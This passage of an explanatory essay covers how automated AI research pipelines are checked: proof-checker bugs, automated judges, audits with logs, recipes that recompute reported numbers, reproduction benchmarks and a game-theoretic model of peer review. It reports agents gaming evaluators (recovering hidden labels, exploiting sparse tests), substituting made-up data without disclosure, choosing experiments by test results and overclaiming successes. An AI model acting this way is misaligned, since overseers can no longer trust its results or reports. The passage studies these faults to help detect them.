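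Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician can still check a nine-line statement. But no program can certify every translation, so that task still requires judgement.

The checker can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in Lean's kernel. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the false proof too, because of an unrelated bug.

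The episode illustrates how programs fail and how people repair them. Another researcher reduced the false proof to a few lines and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Anyone could then recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them has a machine-checked proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent and the compiler and other supporting software work properly. Nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for a language-model reviewer.

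### Are programs safe from gaming?

The kernel bug is a rare failure in unusually careful software. Agents find flaws in research code that are far easier to exploit. Akhbari describes how AAR's agents got around a hidden test set. One agent submitted each of the two possible labels for an example and compared the scores. The higher score revealed the correct label, so the agent could recover hidden labels without opening the test file. Other agents ran the unit tests directly and read off the answers, or found that guessing the most common answer to a set of maths problems scored well.

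The last of these is particularly awkward because the shortcut also worked on the held-out data. A hidden test set protects against memorized answers, but not against a pattern that the hidden and visible data share. Akhbari also cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which catalogued 103 cases in which leading models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without anyone prompting them to.

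AlphaEvolve has exploited its evaluators too. If a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the evaluator tests it at a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass and may well score better than any valid solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports loopholes of this kind. The usual remedy is exact arithmetic or a proof that covers the gaps, though either makes the evaluator slower.

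Programs can be exploited too, but they have two advantages over learned judges. The first is that persuasive writing has no effect on them, so the Llama model that raised its scores by vouching for its own answers could not have raised its score on a unit test that way. The second is that once somebody finds a loophole in a program, they can usually reproduce and close it. A judge's preference for confident abstracts is harder to fix because it has no single location in the model, and the next version may keep it.

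In some cases a judge can catch flaws that don't show up in a measured score. In their work on research agents, Li and colleagues had an agent build sets of test problems that other models would find hard. A low score could mean that a problem was hard, broken or impossible, so an agent rewarded for low scores could write impossible problems. They therefore ran the agent's own reference solution first and required it to score at least 0.9, which filters out most impossible problems. They also had model judges read the problems. One judge found that supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, which made the problems far easier than intended. In another critique, a judge found that a "textbook chapter" among the sources was a copy of a university department's home page.

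The judges there were the same model as the agent that built the problems, so they may well have missed faults that the agent also tended to overlook. But no one had written a program to test whether an evidence file gave too much away, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one that worked for every possible file.

### Why pipelines still need judges

Novelty and importance are the main things that a program cannot score. In a few areas, a program can check a narrow kind of novelty. For example, if the best known procedure uses 49 multiplications, one that uses 48 is new. Most research has no such record to check against, so deciding whether an idea is new means comparing its meaning with that of earlier work that may be worded differently. Zhang and colleagues describe a learned judge that retrieves related papers before judging novelty. It matched expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas,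 a respectable result on a small sample.

Importance is even harder to measure with a program. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it doesn't distinguish a trivial identity from the classification of finite simple groups. For OpenAI's manuscripts, Leech and colleagues relied on mathematicians' reactions to assess the significance of individual results. They also note that OpenAI claimed to have solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, and that AI models produced the ranking. So even where a program had checked the proofs, a learned judge had decided which problems counted as important.

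A pipeline that writes whole papers needs answers to such questions at every stage, from which idea to pursue to which result to put in the abstract. The AI Scientist's tree search uses a language model to choose between experiments even though it has measured numbers available. The way a developer combines the two kinds of score can decide whether a paper passes. Suppose the program finds no real reduction in error and gives the classifier paper 2 out of 10, while the judge gives it 9 for importance and 9 for clarity. The average is 6.7, which would pass a threshold of 6. If the developer instead requires the measurement to succeed before the judge reads anything, the paper fails however well it is written.

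## Which checks tie a score to the evidence

Paper E, the winner of the invented run, had an untuned baseline, and its reviewer had no way to see that it was untuned. Whether a check can catch a fault like that depends on what the checker examines. Rereading the manuscript takes almost no effort. Opening the run's files, repeating the experiment or asking an expert takes more, but tells the checker more about what happened.

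Some mechanical checks need only the manuscript. A test called GRIM looks for reported averages that are impossible for the sample size, such as an average of 3.47 from ten whole-number ratings. A program called statcheck recomputes p-values from the statistics printed beside them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond fabrication* that when researchers ran statcheck on roughly a quarter of a million p-values, about half of the papers they came from contained a mismatch. But an invented table whose numbers agree with one another passes both tests.

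### Four faults that a manuscript can hide

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist for faults that might not show in a finished paper. They invented a task that could not have been in the language models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule sorts the rows into two classes. For example, a row might belong to the first class only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The pipeline has to develop a classifier and write a paper about it. Their earlier version of the article, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), gives the detailed results.

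To see how the pipelines choose benchmarks, the experimenters gave them 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names, listed the best known score on each, and asked them to pick four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist picked from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the experimenters left out the scores. A high known score is also harder to beat, so this may not have been a search for easy wins. A reader of the resulting paper can't tell which 16 datasets the pipeline passed over.

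To test for data leakage, the experimenters secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the pipeline had used the test labels in training. They found no sign of this in 20 runs of each pipeline. The AI Scientist did report 100% accuracy three times and 97% once, but in those runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Its papers did not always disclose the swap. Agent Laboratory made a similar swap in two runs and disclosed neither.

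The test for metric misuse used two equally reasonable kinds of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Deliberately corrupted test labels lowered one of the two scores, which gave the pipeline a reason to drop it. Agent Laboratory seems mostly to have followed the order of its instructions. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape score was the lower one. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss.

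The last fault is selection after the fact, in which a pipeline runs many experiments and reports the one that did best on the test data. In both pipelines a language model chooses which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues gave it five finished experiments from one project. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and asked again:

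| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original results | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

A chooser that ignored the test results would have made the same choices both times. The language models in these pipelines are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the fault comes from the design, because both pipelines show the chooser the test results, and a stronger model would still be given them. A developer could fix the problem by leaving the results out.

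To test whether such faults could be detected, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit a set of projects, half of them faulty. The model had separate instructions for each of the four faults and for a fifth (undisclosed changes to the data). When it had only the manuscript, it was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A second opinion

Having a second judge read the same manuscript reduces random error, but both judges lack the same information, and an exploit that works on one can work on the other.

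Judges can disagree even when they have the files. In a benchmark called Into the Unknown, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra checked all 135 submissions for integrity, including whether the reported numbers matched the recorded results, and only 21 passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same criteria. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same submission, so chance does not explain the gap.

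The two judges ranked the agents' vendors in the same order, so a second judge may help confirm that one group of systems is better than another, although 30 papers is a small sample. A second judge is less useful for deciding whether a particular paper is good enough. Only five of the 30 papers passed both judges, so a developer who required both would keep fewer than half of the papers that Claude alone would accept.

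### What the logs and code add

When Luo and colleagues gave their auditor the run's logs and code as well as the manuscript, its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5% and its F1 score from 0.42 to 0.81. If these overall figures pool all the cases, the auditor caught about a third of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean ones when it had only the manuscript, and it caught about 79% and wrongly flagged about 16% when it also had the logs and code.

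Part of the improvement may come from how the experimenters built the test. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the pipelines' own work, so they inserted examples. The 2025 version describes making the leakage examples by editing the code and the logs. If the manuscripts stayed as they were, nobody could have found those leaks by reading them. But the examples of poor benchmark choice and selection after the fact arose naturally, and the records helped with those too. (The 2025 version reports a smaller rise, from 51.4% to 74.0%, over four faults instead of five.)

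The auditor would also be less reliable in use than its 81.5% accuracy on a half-faulty set suggests. If one project in ten had a fault, about two thirds of the projects it flagged would be clean. The auditor was also given the fault to look for each time. Luo and colleagues warn that it may miss faults that it has no rule for or that leave no trace in the logs. A deleted run would be one example.

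### Real numbers in the wrong place

An auditor that reads everything gives a verdict on the whole project. Some checks from 2026 instead examine one number at a time, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 Into the Unknown submissions, of which 211 were results rather than settings. They traced 158 of these to the right result in the agent's files. Of the other 53, only six appeared nowhere in the files. The remaining 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation printed as an average error, or the baseline's score credited to the new method. One reported result matched only a line recording how long a step had taken. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the submissions, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

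Searching the files for each printed number would catch invented numbers, but it accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers here, because nearly all of them occur somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. For example, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" should match an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program then tries ten slightly different values in place of the printed one, and certifies the number only if none of them has an equally good match.

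The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and people had traced 78 of those, or 92%. Across all submissions, though, it certifies only about 23% of the numbers, and most of the uncertified ones are fine. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognized nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. On examples not used for tuning, when both judged a number traceable, they were right 51 times out of 52. For the remaining numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the language model to decide which ones people should look at first.

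The program makes no model calls, so it costs little to run, but it ran out of time on 15 of the 135 submissions because their result files were so large. Its main limitation is that it doesn't check how the results in the result files were produced. If the training data contained the test examples, the program would still certify the inflated accuracy, because it would be in the right file under the right label. The program would also certify a result that an agent had written into the file without running anything.

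### Recomputing each number as it is written

*PaperAnchor* avoids the search by making the writing agent state where each number comes from. With each result, the agent must supply a few lines of Python, called a recipe, that compute the unrounded value from the raw data. A program runs the recipe and checks that its output rounds to the printed number. The recipe can't contain the number itself, and it must read a data file that existed before the writing began and has not changed since.

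The experimenters planted 138 errors in 24 drafts. Most of these made the paper's own method look better. A writing agent then revised each draft once in response to a review, under one of several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent may run the check if it wants to | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
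| Audit by a larger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |

Giving this writing agent the option to run the check made almost no difference, but running it automatically removed every error. That held even when the instructions told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. The check usually takes under a second and needs no model call. The agent also added only 10 to 13 new numbers per paper with the rule about recipes, compared with about 31 without it.

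Planted errors are easier for this method to catch than natural ones, because each planted error began as a correct number with a working recipe. The experimenters also examined a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had written themselves, and recomputed 122 by hand. They found 16 errors, of which the check caught 14. In the two it missed, the recipe correctly computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series where the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones.

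That gap is close to the fault that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found most often. If an agent mistakes the baseline's file for the new method's, its recipe will load the wrong file, return the printed number and pass. Each recipe includes a line describing in words what it computes, which a second reader can compare with the sentence, but the program doesn't make this check. The program would also pass paper E, whose numbers follow exactly from an unfair comparison.

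### Running the experiment again

Rerunning an experiment can expose a result file that nobody could have produced honestly. But it takes more resources than any other automated check, and a failed rerun is hard to interpret.

*RECLAIM* measures how well agents can reproduce results from papers. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and set one result to reproduce, a margin of error and a computing budget for each. For one paper, the target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard image test. The agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded the attempt from the logs and saved outputs, ignoring the agent's own claim of success and giving no credit for copying the target number from the paper. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of three human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82 for deciding which attempts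 had succeeded.

| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 33 | 27% |
| No code, so the agent must write it | 33 | 15% |

Four agents made one attempt at each paper, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents usually stopped well before they had to. The benchmark left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest current models might do considerably better.

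Grading from logs was essential because the agents' own counts were unreliable. The agents claimed 128 successes in total. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the grader confirmed only ten, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. A pipeline that reran its own experiments but relied on the agents' reports of the results would have gained little.

At these success rates, a failed reproduction is very weak evidence against a paper. If 90% of papers report genuine results, and an agent reproduces 41% of those and none of the others, a failed attempt lowers the chance that a result is genuine only from 90% to 84%. In 76 of the attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but did not get the target result, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, chance or the paper caused the failure. Reproduction should be easier for a pipeline that checks its own work, since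 it has the original code and can keep the original machine setup.

A successful rerun is much more informative than a failed one, but only about whether the code produces the reported number. Rerunning paper E's code would reproduce its untuned baseline, along with any other fault in the code.

### What is left for an expert

An expert who reads only the manuscript has much the same limits as a model that reads only the manuscript. For instance, the reviewers of The AI Scientist's workshop paper could not see that its test and training data overlapped.

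When the files are available, researchers still judge automated checks against checks by people. In the *PaperAnchor* study, people found 16 errors by hand, including two that both language models had missed when auditing the same numbers. People also make mistakes. When one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labellers labelled 20 numbers a second time without seeing the first labels, only 75% of the labels matched.

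Experts are too slow to trace every number in every draft, but programs can do much of that work. Experts' time seems better used on questions that no existing program can answer, such as whether the comparison was fair to the older method, or whether the experiment tests the idea at all. In paper E's case, an expert who opened the logs would see that the new method was tried with eight settings and the old one with only one.

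### A concern that cannot stop a paper

Finding an error doesn't help if the paper still passes review. *PaperAnchor* changed five numbers in each of 60 real papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews by language models quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. Yet a single wrong number barely lowered the score, and all five lowered it by only about three points out of 100. For two of the three reviewers, the drop from all five was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

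A loop that keeps the higher-scoring version of a paper uses only the score, so it would often keep wrong numbers that the review had pointed out. When the agents in the placement study corrected their errors, a fresh reviewer gave the papers no higher marks than before. For a reviewer's objection to affect the outcome, the system needs a rule that sends the paper back whatever its score. Into the Unknown has such a rule, under which scientific merit can't make up for failing any integrity criterion.

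A check that can block a paper needs a low rate of false alarms, which rules out some of the checks above. Blocking every paper with an uncertified number would stop nearly all of them, including many with no errors. Recomputation is better suited to blocking because it returns the correct value, so the writer can fix the text immediately. In the *PaperAnchor* tests, sending the agent a message about the errors worked as well as blocking the paper, because the agent corrected every number flagged. A writer trained to raise its review score might correct fewer of them, and then the ability to block would matter more.

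The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) left that power with people. Each of 22,977 papers received at least two human reviews and one written by a system built on GPT-5. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a survey of those involved. About half of the committee members and chairs who answered thought the AI reviews had found problems that human reviewers would have missed. Only about one in seven said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it had not. Respondents also complained that the AI reviews made too much of minor issues, so people may have been right to ignore some of the criticisms.

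Verma also led an experiment that shows why a conference might want a model's criticisms without its decision to accept or reject. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models would have accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, about two thirds.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

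Careful checking takes effort, and authors and reviewers may have little reason to make that effort if others don't. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a population of authors and a population of reviewers. Some authors do research designed mainly to be accepted, and the rest explore questions whose value is less certain. Some reviews are quick and rely on signs of quality such as familiar structure, and the rest are careful. Authors and reviewers can each be people or machines.

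For an author, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work over exploratory work is

D_A(y) = α + βy, where α = c_T − c_A + BΔ_C and β = B(Δ_M − Δ_C)

- *B* is what an acceptance is worth to the author.
- *c_T* and *c_A* are the costs of exploratory and acceptance-oriented research.
- *Δ_C* is how much likelier careful reviewers are to accept an acceptance-oriented paper than an exploratory one, and *Δ_M* is the same difference for quick reviewers. Either can be negative.

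For a reviewer, the advantage of a quick review over a careful one is

D_R(x) = γ + κx

Here *γ* is the time a quick review saves when every author does exploratory work, minus the reviewer's benefit from accuracy and any other disadvantage of being quick, and *κ* is how much more attractive quick reviews become as acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload.

In each population, whichever practice pays better spreads. There are two stable outcomes if *β* and *κ* are positive and

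α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ

The left condition means that authors benefit more from exploration than from acceptance-oriented work when all reviews are careful, and less when all are quick. The right condition means that reviewers benefit more from careful reviewing than from quick reviewing when all authors explore, and less when none do. A community can therefore settle into either exploration with careful review or acceptance-oriented work with quick review, depending on where it starts and how fast each side adjusts. In the second state, which is worse, a lone author who switches to exploration gets fewer papers accepted, and a lone reviewer who switches to careful checking just has more work.

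Liu and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers, which they did not estimate from any real conference. An acceptance is worth 1, exploratory research costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and quick reviewers do the reverse. The equations become

D_A(y) = −0.1 + 0.4y and D_R(x) = −0.2 + 0.4x

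Authors therefore gain by switching to acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, and reviewers gain by being quick once more than half of authors do such work. Both stable outcomes have an acceptance rate of 65%, so the conference's statistics would look the same. But if an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 when authors do exploratory work and 0.39 when they do acceptance-oriented work.

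Smaldino and McElreath described a related process among human scientists in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their model, labs tend to copy the methods of those that publish most, so weak methods can spread without anyone intending to cheat. Liu and colleagues add reviewers who also adapt, in a game where low-effort papers lower the quality of reviewing and poor reviewing in turn rewards such papers.

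Audits can break this cycle. Suppose that the conference pays outside experts to review a share *a* of the papers carefully, and that their verdicts decide those cases. The author's advantage from acceptance-oriented work becomes

α + β(1 − a)y

In the worse state every unaudited review is quick, so *y* is 1. With half of the papers audited, the advantage is −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and authors have no reason to change. With 80% audited it is −0.02, so exploration becomes slightly better for authors and begins to spread. The critical share of audited papers is 1 + α/β, or 75%. Once fewer than half of the authors do acceptance-oriented work, the remaining reviewers also gain by being careful. The conference can then end the audits if both populations have moved far enough, but if it stops too early, the community slides back. Paying reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2 for careful reviews would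 also be enough, by changing their behaviour first.

The 75% threshold depends entirely on the chosen numbers, and the formula shows how it changes with them. If automation increased the saving from acceptance-oriented research from 0.1 to 0.15 per paper, the conference would have to audit more than 87.5% of papers. At a saving of 0.2 or more, even auditing every paper would not make exploration the better choice.

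Audits also fail if the auditors can't tell the two kinds of work apart. If careful reviewers who read only the manuscripts accepted both kinds at the same rate, *Δ_C* would be zero and *α* would be 0.1, so researchers would gain more from acceptance-oriented work however many papers the conference audited. Luo and colleagues' auditor was barely better than chance when given only the manuscript, so a conference that audits papers would probably have to require the logs and code as well.
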